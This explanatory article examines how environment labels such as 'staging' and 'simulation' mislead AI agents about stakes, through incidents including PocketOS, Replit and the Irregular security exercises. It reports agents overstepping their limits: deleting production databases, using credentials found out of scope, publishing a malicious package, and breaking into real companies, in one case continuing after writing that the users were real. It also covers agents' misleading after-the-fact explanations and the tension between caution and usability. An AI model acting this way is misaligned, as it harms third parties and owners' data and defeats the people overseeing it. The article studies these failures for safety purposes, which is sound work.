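# Environment labels as misleading cues to stakes for autonomous agents

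## What an environment label says and what it leaves out

In software engineering, an environment is a computer system, or a group of systems, on which a team runs a program. Most teams keep several so that they can make their mistakes before customers can see them. Programmers first try their changes in a development environment, often their own laptop. They then move the changes to staging, a copy of the live system for testing before release, and finally to production, the live system that serves real users and holds real data. Larger organisations add more environments for particular kinds of testing, and the borders between environments vary from firm to firm.

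An environment label, such as "staging", "test", "sandbox" or "this is a simulation", is any name, banner, variable or instruction that indicates what kind of system someone is working in. People have long used these labels to judge quickly how careful to be. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, now read the same labels. In April 2026 an agent on a staging task deleted the live database of the software company PocketOS. *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four more incidents, in which one of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems after reading that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

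### Staging, sandbox and simulation

A staging system is more useful the more closely it resembles production. Teams therefore give it the same software and settings, and some staging systems connect directly to production databases and services. The name "staging" is still accurate for these systems because it describes what the team uses them for, not what they connect to.

The name can also go out of date within minutes. In blue–green deployment, a way of releasing software, a team keeps two servers. One handles public requests while the team installs and tests the new version on the other. The team then redirects public requests to the server with the new version. This changes that server from staging to production, so a note written earlier that day describing it as staging is now wrong, although nobody made a mistake.

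"Sandbox" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In computer security, it is an environment meant to be closed off, so that actions inside it have no effects outside. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an environment where an untrusted program runs with only essential permissions and usually cannot use the file system or the network. Programmers also use the word more loosely, for a private working copy or a test system where they can experiment without touching the live one. This looser kind of sandbox may have a full internet connection, and an agent that finds the word in a folder name cannot tell from the word alone which kind it is in.

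In a simulation, programs or scripted characters stand in for real services and people. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) says that acting in a simulation is cheaper than acting in the real world, easier to do on a large scale, and safer where real side effects would be unacceptable. Because simulations are safer, people often build them for the tasks they would least like an agent to perform for real. If an environment is falsely labeled a simulation, the agent may well be doing something dangerous.

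In a capture-the-flag exercise, a type of security test, the participant must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the practice networks for such tests commonly include realistic details. Realism alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent has strayed outside the exercise.

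### How a label reaches an agent

A language model can act only by producing text. Software around the model reads that text, runs any command or request it contains (a "tool call"), and returns the output as more text. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times in one task. The model gets all its information about its surroundings as text, so a label, a list of files and an error message reach it in much the same form.

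To act on another system, an agent usually needs a credential, such as a password, key or token. The receiving system checks whether the credential is valid and whether its holder may perform the operation. It doesn't check the sending machine's name unless someone has set up a rule to block requests from staging machines. Without such a rule, a production database will delete a table if a staging machine sends the command with a valid administrator's password.

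An agent's reach is the set of systems, data and people it can affect with its credentials and connections. Its scope is the set of systems and actions authorised by whoever set the task. Neither determines the other, and an agent can often reach systems that nobody meant it to touch.

Labels turn up in many places, and the table gives typical ones.

| Place | What the agent reads | Usual origin of the text |
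|---|---|---|
| Hostname (a machine's network name) | `staging-1` | The person or script that created the machine |
| Variable | `APP_ENV=staging` | The team's deployment settings |
| Folder name | `/srv/staging/` | The same settings, or a programmer's habit |
| Banner | "TEST SYSTEM" at login or across a web page | A template that copies the variable |
| Task prompt | "This is a simulation" | A person, often relying on one of the other labels or on a colleague |

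Some environment labels also control how a program runs. ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's framework for building websites, reads a variable with the values Development, Staging and Production, and applies different security and debugging settings for each. Such a variable is good evidence of how the program will behave, but not of which database password someone put in the same file.

The last column matters because labels that share an origin do not confirm each other. Suppose three labels are each wrong one time in twenty. If three people wrote them after checking the machine separately, so that their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together about once in 8,000 cases. If a script copied all three from one setting, they would be wrong together one time in twenty, as often as a single label. The same applies to a statement in the task prompt. In the exercises that went wrong at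 Anthropic, the assurance that there was no internet access rested on a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner, so repeating it in more places would not have added evidence that it was true.

Agents can also add misleading labels of their own. On long tasks, the surrounding software periodically has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined such a summary from a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. It contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which misleadingly described real people and real parts of the environment as simulated. A model that resumes work from a summary like that reads its own earlier interpretation presented as fact.

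### What sets the stakes

The stakes of an action are the harm it could do, weighted by how likely that harm is and how hard it is to undo. They depend first on which systems the agent can affect, and also on the data those systems hold. If someone filled a staging database with a copy of the customer table, a leak from it would expose real people's addresses.

The stakes also depend on whether anyone can reverse the action. Deleting a table does little harm if the team has a recent backup and knows how to restore it, but a great deal if it has none. Nobody can unsend an email. Effects on third parties need separate attention because outsiders have not agreed to take part in the test, may not know it is happening, and may have no backup of their own.

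Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, gives Claude a similar list of factors, including the probability of harm, its severity and reversibility, the number of people it affects and whether consent was given. A label can be one piece of evidence about the probability of harm, but it has much less to do with the other factors.

An invented example shows how an environment label can be accurate and still be a poor guide to the stakes. A company that takes bookings for veterinary clinics has a staging server named `staging-1`. Programmers test there, customers never see it, and the pets in its database are made up. Prices change often, so a programmer wrote a nightly job that copies the price list from production to staging. To give the job access to the production database, the programmer used the administrator's password, which allows its holder to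 change records as well as read them, and saved it on `staging-1` in a connection setting named `PRICES_DB`.

A year later the price list on staging is full of duplicates, and someone asks an agent to empty and reload it. The agent checks the hostname, the folder and the variable `APP_ENV`, and all three correctly read "staging". It then searches the settings for a price database, finds `PRICES_DB`, connects and empties the table. This is the production database, so every clinic's prices disappear from the booking site.

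No label in this story was false. The person who set the task had authorised changes only to the staging price list, but the saved password also gave the agent access to the production list. If the agent had compared the address in `PRICES_DB` with the address of the staging database, it would have seen that they were different.

Small changes to the story alter the stakes a great deal, even though the server is called `staging-1` in every version. If the password had allowed only reading, the production database would have rejected the command and the mistake would have done no harm. With a ten-minute-old backup, the company would have had a short outage and lost a few edits. If the table had contained the animals' medical records and there was no backup, the loss would have been permanent.

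### Two ways to be wrong

An agent, or a person supervising one, can mistake a real system for a test. The agent's actions can then damage the real system, and the harm often falls on people who had no part in the decision.

There is some evidence on how often models mistake real use for evaluation. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when OpenAI asked its models to classify records of conversations as one or the other, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic as evaluation, compared with almost 100% of the material from traditional test sets. Because the model was asked directly, this result does not show how often the mistake arises unprompted or how often it changes what a model does. Järviniemi and colleagues cite another OpenAI figure, a 0.76% rate of "simulation awareness" in the company's internal deployment traffic, where models were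 doing real work. Both figures are OpenAI's measurements of its own models. The percentages are small, but even at the lower rate, an agent that performs thousands of tasks would make the mistake many times.

Training may contribute to the error. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, and suggests that its models may therefore lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are uncertain. This would help explain the error, because guessing "simulation" would usually have been right during training. It is only a hypothesis, and the company did not find a single root cause for the behaviour it investigated.

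The opposite mistake, treating a test environment as a real system, does less dramatic harm. Staging exists so that people can break things in it, and an agent that asks permission before every deletion there defeats that purpose. Protective software can obstruct testing in the same way. Anthropic does not use its cyber classifiers, which detect and block hacking, in cybersecurity evaluations because they would flag so much of the activity being evaluated.

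Excess caution also irritates users, and developers respond to that. Anthropic trained two versions of its model Mythos 5. One included some early training environments for teaching the model to respect boundaries, while the other left them out and used updated rewards that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it. It now thinks leaving out the boundary training was a mistake. Because the versions differed in both respects, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of penalising questions, but it shows that developers can give more weight to the daily annoyance of a hesitant agent than to a rarer danger that testers have not yet seen.

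An evaluator testing a model's conduct may want the model to believe the test is real, because its behaviour then better predicts what it would do in deployment. An agent doing ordinary work has to weigh the risk of treating a real environment as a test against the risk of being needlessly cautious in a test. Anthropic's constitution says it is "prudent to behave as if consequences may be real", but it also warns Claude against treating unhelpfulness as automatically safe. How much caution is justified depends on the probability and size of the possible harm.

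"Taking it for a test" can mean two things. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that someone is testing it. Simulation belief is a model's belief that the systems and people it acts on are not real, whether or not it thinks anyone is judging it. Järviniemi and colleagues explain that a model may misbehave more than it would in deployment if it notices a simulation, but less if it recognises a test of its alignment.

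When an agent causes an accident in an environment with a reassuring label such as "test", an investigation needs to establish whether the label was false, or whether it described the machine correctly but didn't show what other systems the machine could affect. It also needs to establish whether the agent would have acted differently under a "production" label, or was so focused on finishing the task that the label made little difference. Other relevant facts are what other evidence the agent had at the time and whether the people and programs supervising it relied on the same label.

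## A staging task that deleted a live database: PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage bookings, payments, customers and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent working on a task in PocketOS's staging environment deleted the company's production database. The two detailed accounts of the incident both come from parties with something at stake. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day. Abdelwahab replied soon afterwards with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on the blog of Railway, which hosted the database.

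### The deletion

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes that it was doing routine work in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that a password or key did not match what another system expected. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the disk on which a hosted service keeps its data.

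To do so, the agent needed a credential that Railway would accept. It searched for one and found a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send the company commands, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. The agent used it to send a single command, `volumeDelete`, which specified a volume's ID but no environment. Railway's API accepted the token, required no confirmation and deleted the volume in nine seconds.

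The volume held the production data, and its backups disappeared with it. Railway's *Backups* documentation page warns that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", and Crane took this to mean that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab instead says the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in Railway's customer dashboard. Either way, the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

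The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent that Saturday helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long Railway had gone without being able to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records.

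Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reproduced a 27 April post in which Crane said Railway's chief executive had told him so, and Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all its data back. Abdelwahab also mentions offsite "disaster backups", which Railway keeps for events such as hardware failure even if a customer has set up no backups, though he doesn't explicitly say the recovered data came from them. Customers would be unwise to count on these copies, because Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide to protecting one common type of database, still said in October 2026 that only copies exported elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume.

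### Railway's delayed deletion

Railway already had some protection against accidental deletion. When a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before removing the data. On 3 April, Railway (2026) announced the same delay for whole projects deleted from the command line. But the API, which the agent used, still deleted volumes immediately.

When Crane reported the loss, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", but the company's documentation suggests otherwise. Abdelwahab calls the deletion route a "legacy endpoint", yet in mid-April Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* listed volume deletion among its ordinary examples and stated that it was permanent.

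Railway's support staff had also explained the gap to another customer that month. On 13 April, the forum user antjanlaban (2026, *Postgress volume lost*) was trying to fix a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The user deleted one with the same API command, and it turned out to hold the production data. An employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, and the thread does not mention a recovery.

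After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to volumes deleted through the API, and it now delays deleting their backups too. The delay apparently does not cover volumes that a customer wipes and reuses. In May, a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, offered the 48-hour window only for a deleted volume.

The new delay has also confused people. In August the forum user meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletion was broken, because the API returned a success message but the volume stayed on the list. The volume was still in its 48-hour delay, which the message didn't mention, and meirelon had kept repeating the command. An agent that reads the same message can't tell from it that the deletion can still be undone.

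### The agent's explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", and that it had not checked whether the volume's ID was shared across environments. If that explanation is accurate, the incident is a clear case of an environment label making an agent careless.

The reply is weak evidence for that. A language model has no log of its motives to consult when asked. It writes a plausible answer from the text in its context, which by then included the command, its result, the agent's rules and a question from a man who had just lost his database. A model could write the same apology from this material even if it had never considered, before the call, which environment the volume belonged to. Experiments described later show that beliefs a model states before it acts can also mislead. The Verge's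 *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot itself had supplied some of them.

Parts of the agent's reply can be checked. Crane agrees that he never asked for a deletion, and both he and Abdelwahab give the command that the agent sent. The agent's claim that it violated every principle it was given is harder to accept as stated. The one system rule it quoted at length forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule doesn't literally cover deleting volumes. The agent sensibly applied the rule to the deletion afterwards, but that doesn't show it was considering the rule when it acted.

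The statement about staging fits at least three errors. The agent may have assumed that anything it could reach from a staging task was part of staging, in which case a "production" label would probably have made it more careful.

The agent may instead have known that a production system existed and misunderstood the command. Railway's guide distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume as it exists in one environment, and `volumeDelete` takes a volume ID. An agent that found an ID while looking at staging could have wrongly believed that deleting the volume would affect only staging. In that case, clearer documentation would have helped more than a different label. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains where the agent got the ID.

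The agent may also have been focused on removing an obstacle and not considered environments at all, in which case the label made no difference. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need a record of what the agent wrote and looked up before the call, and preferably several reruns with the label changed. Crane's post contains only the final command and the later apology.

### What would have prevented the loss

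Railway's API checked the token, not the word "staging", so the label could have mattered only by influencing the agent's decision. We don't know whether it did. The accident of 13 April shows that the command could destroy production data without a staging label, since antjanlaban's post doesn't mention one, but it doesn't show that the label was harmless at PocketOS.

The token's authority is a much more certain part of the explanation. If the token had only been able to change web addresses, Railway would have rejected the command whatever the agent believed, though the agent might then have looked for another token. Crane says that he did not know the token could delete volumes, that Railway gave no warning when he created it, and that PocketOS would never have stored it had he known.

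He goes further and writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it gives complete control. Abdelwahab disputes this. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, for a workspace (a team's shared area), for a project and for a single environment within a project. It also has a separate system through which users grant permissions to outside applications. PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest kind. Railway's *Public API* describes it as able to do anything its owner may do. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

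Both men are partly right. Narrower tokens existed, but they restricted only where a token applied, not what it could do. A token limited to the staging environment should have stopped this deletion. But Crane needed to manage web addresses, and if those belonged to the live service, the narrowest suitable token would have been a production token. Nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that a token able to change those addresses would have been unable to delete a volume.

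Railway's *Changelog #0315* (November 2026) announced that a workspace's administrators could see and revoke all of its workspace tokens. Previously, only a token's creator could do so. This makes forgotten workspace tokens easier to find, but the announcement does not cover account tokens like the one at PocketOS.

A confirmation step is less certain to have helped, because that depends on who confirms and what they are shown. Crane complains that Railway never asked anyone to type "DELETE", but an agent that had already searched for a token and composed a command could probably have typed that too. Crane recognizes this and asks for confirmations that an agent cannot complete, such as approval by text message or email. A message reading "Delete the production database of PocketOS?" would very likely have stopped the deletion, but one that showed only the volume's ID might not have if the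 recipient knew that the agent was working in staging.

The 48-hour delay would have prevented almost all of the damage, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes and would have had two days to cancel the deletion. It would not have prevented the command or the interruption that followed. The delay also works regardless of what the agent was thinking.

Separate backups would also have helped. With a copy from the previous night stored at another company, PocketOS would have lost a day's bookings at most, instead of three months' worth until Railway found the data. A Railway customer, tlonny, had already raised this danger publicly in the forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. tlonny often wiped test volumes and worried about wiping production by accident and losing the backups with it. Another user suggested keeping a copy outside Railway. Even without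 AI, a person who regularly does something harmless in one environment could accidentally do it in another where it would be disastrous.

### Who was to blame

Crane calls the incident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". He considers Railway's share arguably worse than Cursor's because its design affected every customer with production data on the platform. He faults Cursor, citing its advertised "Destructive Guardrails" and a list of earlier incidents, including one in December 2025 in which an agent kept running commands after the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". He leaves the model's responsibility for another article. He mainly concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems that receive its commands must enforce the limits.

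Abdelwahab starts instead with the request, which carried a valid token and which Railway's API treated as it would have treated one from an engineer's script. He attributes much of what happened to how agents behave, writing that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things, while an agent often doesn't or has a mistaken idea of the difference. This is a general impression from a company that had reason to look for causes outside its own product, and he offers no evidence about this particular agent. But he also admits the problems with the token and the immediate deletion, and Railway fixed the deletion problem within days. Tom's Hardware read his article as accepting some of the blame.

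The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss partly to PocketOS's decision to give an AI agent access to production. Crane's account doesn't quite support this, since he says the agent found a token nobody had meant it to use. A user replying to sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, made the more accurate criticism that customers should be fine if they don't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". That criticism is fair, because PocketOS stored a powerful credential where its agent could read it, even if it did not know how powerful the credential was.

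### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, a Replit agent had deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Replit is a platform on which people build applications by describing what they want to an AI agent. The user, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had been using it for about nine days. Fortune (2025) reported that he had declared a "code and action freeze", a period in which nobody may change the live system. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, and the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

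A reassuring label probably didn't cause this, because the agent had instructions not to make changes during the freeze, which is about as strong a signal of high stakes as text can give. The agent later said that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty, an explanation with the same weakness as the one at PocketOS. It was also wrong about something Lemkin could check. It told him that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back to an earlier state, but he tried and it worked. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have been guessing.

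In the Replit case, the environment names misled the customer, SaaStr, rather than the agent. SaaStr admits it never imagined that the preview and development versions of its application would share a database. At the time, Replit gave each application a single database for both development and live use. An agent working "in development" was therefore working on real records, however carefully it checked which environment it was in.

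Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and an investigation, as NDTV reported. Replit began to give applications separate development and production databases, a change it had already announced in an earlier article. Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, describes that article, and the database firm Neon was linking to it by 12 July, days before the deletion became public. As with Railway's 48-hour delay, Replit had thought of the protection before the accident but had not yet applied it where it was needed. Masad also announced better tools for restoring data and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but pointed out that a planning mode still does not enforce a freeze.

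As of December 2026, Replit states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. For most applications, the agent can read production data through a read-only copy. If the agent deletes a column from the development database, the deletion can still reach production when the user publishes the application, but Replit first flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. A customer who removes an entire production database has seven days to ask Replit to restore it.

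The separation took time to reach everyone. Under Replit's older system, copying an application also copied its database address, so the original and the copy used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases only on 8 June 2026, almost a year after Lemkin's loss. Some users found the separation a nuisance. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one suggested reconnecting the production application to the development database, which would recreate the old arrangement.

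Replit's documentation also warns that a user who opens a command line in the workspace may see `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production` even though the workspace is connected to the development database. The variable describes Replit's own platform, not the user's application. To help users find out which database the published application uses, Replit recommends comparing the addresses in the connection settings and looking in the production database for a record recently created in the live application.

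Developers who connect an agent to a database themselves don't get this separation automatically. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, retells a developer's Reddit post from July 2026. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands. While working on the database's structure, the agent used Prisma, a tool that can compare two versions of a structure with the help of a "shadow" database. Prisma empties the shadow database before it starts, because that database is meant to be disposable. No one had told the agent that the live database was disposable, but the agent itself labeled it that way by entering its address in the shadow setting, and Prisma emptied it. This affected all 22 tables, and the developer had to rebuild the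 site, although backups and other sources preserved most of the information.

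## Security exercises labelled as simulations but connected to the internet, 2026

The four Claude incidents left much better evidence than the deletion at PocketOS. Anthropic has transcripts of what the models read and did, including their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. The environment label was also plainly false, because every prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access when Claude could reach the internet.

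The exercises were all capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models for their developers. The models had their normal safety training but, as usual in such tests, not the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products. The incidents consist of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic's prompt described machines that its evaluation partner, Irregular, had set up, and the false statement in it came from a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company sometimes allows controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic also blames a misconfiguration, and says that neither company knew of the open connection until July.

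According to Anthropic, none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag, either. Irregular writes that the instructions in one exercise gave the target's name and its addresses inside the test network. These accounts could both be true, since instructions can give a participant a place to start without forbidding them to go elsewhere.

### A fictional company with a real namesake

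The exercise given to Claude Opus 4.7 involved a fictional company whose name matched a real website. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the flag. It then searched more widely for anything belonging to the company and found the real website.

Opus 4.7 wrote that the website was real, and later that its 433 users were real people. It still downloaded user records, read private data and deleted an account, and it stopped only when the site's server no longer responded. The same thing happened in three other runs of the exercise. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

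The word "simulation" seems to have mattered little to this model. It misjudged the scope of the exercise, assuming that it was allowed to attack the site because the site had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network. It may also have seen accounts already in the database, such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF is short for capture the flag), which Anthropic suspects other AI models had created when they broke in. Those accounts could easily have suggested that the site belonged to the exercise.

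Irregular's engineers had chosen a name that they believed no real company used. The firm normally checks for this but missed the site, which was not widely known. Irregular now plans to repeat the check before each run, because somebody can register a matching web address after the exercise is written. Using names that standards bodies have permanently reserved for examples and tests would avoid the problem altogether.

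Irregular adds that most models stayed inside the test network and only a handful targeted the real site. The site lacked several common protections, so most leading models could have broken into it, and Irregular concludes that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. That is fair for capabilities, but while weak security explains how Opus 4.7 got in so easily, it doesn't explain why the model carried on after writing that the users were real.

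### Mythos 5 and the public package registry

Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet after about 30 actions, using credentials it found inside the exercise. It had also read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package. No package with that name existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and the model decided to publish a malicious one there and wait for its target to install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution, but only if the registry had been simulated.

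The model spent most of its session trying to open an account on the registry. It needed an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, so it looked for ways to pay for a number, including cryptocurrency. Eventually it found an email provider the registry accepted. Anthropic comments that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

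Early on, when Mythos 5 met the registry's protection against automated sign-ups, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", and that publishing the package there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then rejected this possibility for two reasons. It did not recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine, and it took the machines' date of 2026 as proof that the environment was staged. A model's training data ends before its release, so the model can mistake the correct date for one in the future.

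Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so before the registry removed it. Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malicious code. One of these systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database. That company's sandbox was also flawed, because it held credentials that worked outside it. Mythos 5 continued until its session timed out, while it was preparing another package.

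The statement that there was no internet access made evidence of access easy to misread. An agent that is sure it cannot reach the internet will conclude that any website it reaches is an imitation, and that a very realistic website is just a good imitation. This is reasonable for the first website or two, since exercises often contain a few fake ones, but it becomes much less reasonable as the number of working services grows.

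An agent told that it has no internet access should stop believing this once it has reached a payment company, a package registry and several email providers, even if the statement is usually true. Suppose, for illustration, that the statement is false in one exercise out of 100, and that one in 1,000 of the properly closed exercises contains a convincing copy of the public internet. Among 100,000 exercises, 1,000 would have a real connection and 99 would have a convincing copy. The agent is almost certainly in one of these two groups, so the chance that it is on the real internet is about 91%.

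### Two models whose targets disappeared

The third incident involved an unreleased research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. The model's target machine shut down midway through the exercise because someone had configured it to run for only 24 hours. The model searched for the machine and reached the internet through other machines in the exercise.

Unlike Mythos 5, the model tested whether this internet was real, using about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on the question. It found genuine security certificates, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet.

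The model then scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and decided that the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants and that it could attack them. Even if they had belonged to contestants, it would not have had permission to do so. It broke into one company's systems, copied files and installed a program for controlling a machine remotely. More than 200 actions after the break-in, it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. This may have been lucky, because when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

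The fourth incident, the earliest, happened in January 2026 and involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a version saved partway through training. The model accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It correctly recognised that it could no longer solve the task and used a command to give up, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software around the model. The model tried to give up seven more times during the session.

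Between these attempts it kept working. It found the same way out to the internet as the research model, and then a machine belonging to an outside party, where it gained administrator access with a password from a file. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it had used up its token allowance.

This model's chain of thought never described the environment as simulated. 87% of its reasoning steps treated the machines as part of the exercise, and about 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody unconnected with it. Like Opus 4.7, this model went wrong without saying that its targets were unreal, since it only had to think that the exercise included them. Anthropic has analysed this incident much less thoroughly than the other three.

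### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Other developers had used Irregular's exercises, and some of their models had made similar mistakes. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that one of its models had mistaken the real website for the fictional target, exploited a basic weakness and used credentials it found to operate the site. This model, too, had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access. In the same announcement, OpenAI described a separate test at the UK AI Security Institute in which internet access was intentional.

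Meta confirmed a case to Fortune (2026) the same week. The News reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an unnamed company and altered its internal systems. A spokesperson for Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

Google's case became public only on 18 September. *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May. It guessed passwords at one company and used credentials from a public code repository for the other two. Google says the model treated the sites as in scope and stopped each time it identified them as real. Google's own statement is the only evidence for this. If this is accurate, Gemini handled the discovery better than Opus 4.7 did, though only after it had broken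 in.

The software developer and blogger Simon Willison has collected these cases under the heading "accidental cyberattacks". Willison (2026) notes that Google had known about the break-ins since July, and quotes its explanation that they did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped immediately. Other evaluators might still have learned from the cases, particularly since Gemini reacted differently from other models.

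Irregular maintains that the later disclosures are not really separate incidents and that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario. This account fits the name collision but not Anthropic's incidents as a whole, because Mythos 5, the research model and the Opus 4.6 checkpoint were each working on a different exercise. Correcting the company name would have protected one website but left the internet connection open.

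### The search through the transcripts

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own transcripts on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything, although the earliest incident dated from April.

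This first review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them, about 1 in 23,500, led to unauthorised access. The review missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the Opus 4.6 incident among them.

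It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including ordinary training runs and evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, though milder ones may have occurred. It also relied on Claude to judge transcripts written by Claude models, and a persuasive chain of thought can mislead an automated reviewer.

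The figure of 1 in 23,500 covers all 141,006 runs, many of which may have had no open internet connection. The chance that an agent will attack a real system when it has internet access and the prompt wrongly says it doesn't could therefore be much higher. Dividing seven runs by 481 million transcripts would be even less informative, because most of those transcripts never involved this danger. Irregular's own estimate, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, covers a different set of runs.

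Even so, at that rate a failure can be both likely to happen and hard to find. A developer should expect about four bad runs in every 100,000. Irregular typically runs at least several thousand simulations before a model's release, usually within two or three days. Someone reading 100 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 0.4% chance of having a bad run in the sample. They could easily miss it even then, because the trouble tended to start hundreds of steps in, and the legitimate steps in a hacking exercise also look like attacks.

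These failures also cluster, because a mistake in an exercise template is repeated in every run and by every developer who uses the exercise. Four of the six runs in the first review were repetitions of one exercise, with the same company name and the same false statement in the prompt. The number of runs can understate the harm, since Mythos 5's single run put malicious code on 15 outside systems.

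### A disagreement about the cause

On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software around a model that runs its commands.) The models had read that they had no internet access, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. The company also saw signs of improvement across the three models it then knew about, because the oldest, Opus 4.7, had carried on after recognising a real target, while the newest had stopped.

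Anthropic reported in the same post that Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as real, so a false belief in a simulation cannot explain what the model did after that. Anthropic also reported that this incident had the most serious impact of the three.

In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic partly changed its mind. It wrote that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents and should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now thought the models showed biased reasoning, meaning they read evidence selectively to justify what they were doing, and recklessness, meaning they tended to keep trying to complete a task even when this could cause harm. Much of the evidence came from reruns, in which Mythos 5 mostly behaved the same way when Anthropic gave it stronger hints that the internet was real.

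Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. It found no sign that any model pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it was doing. It considers the two faults more serious versions of faults it had already reported in earlier models.

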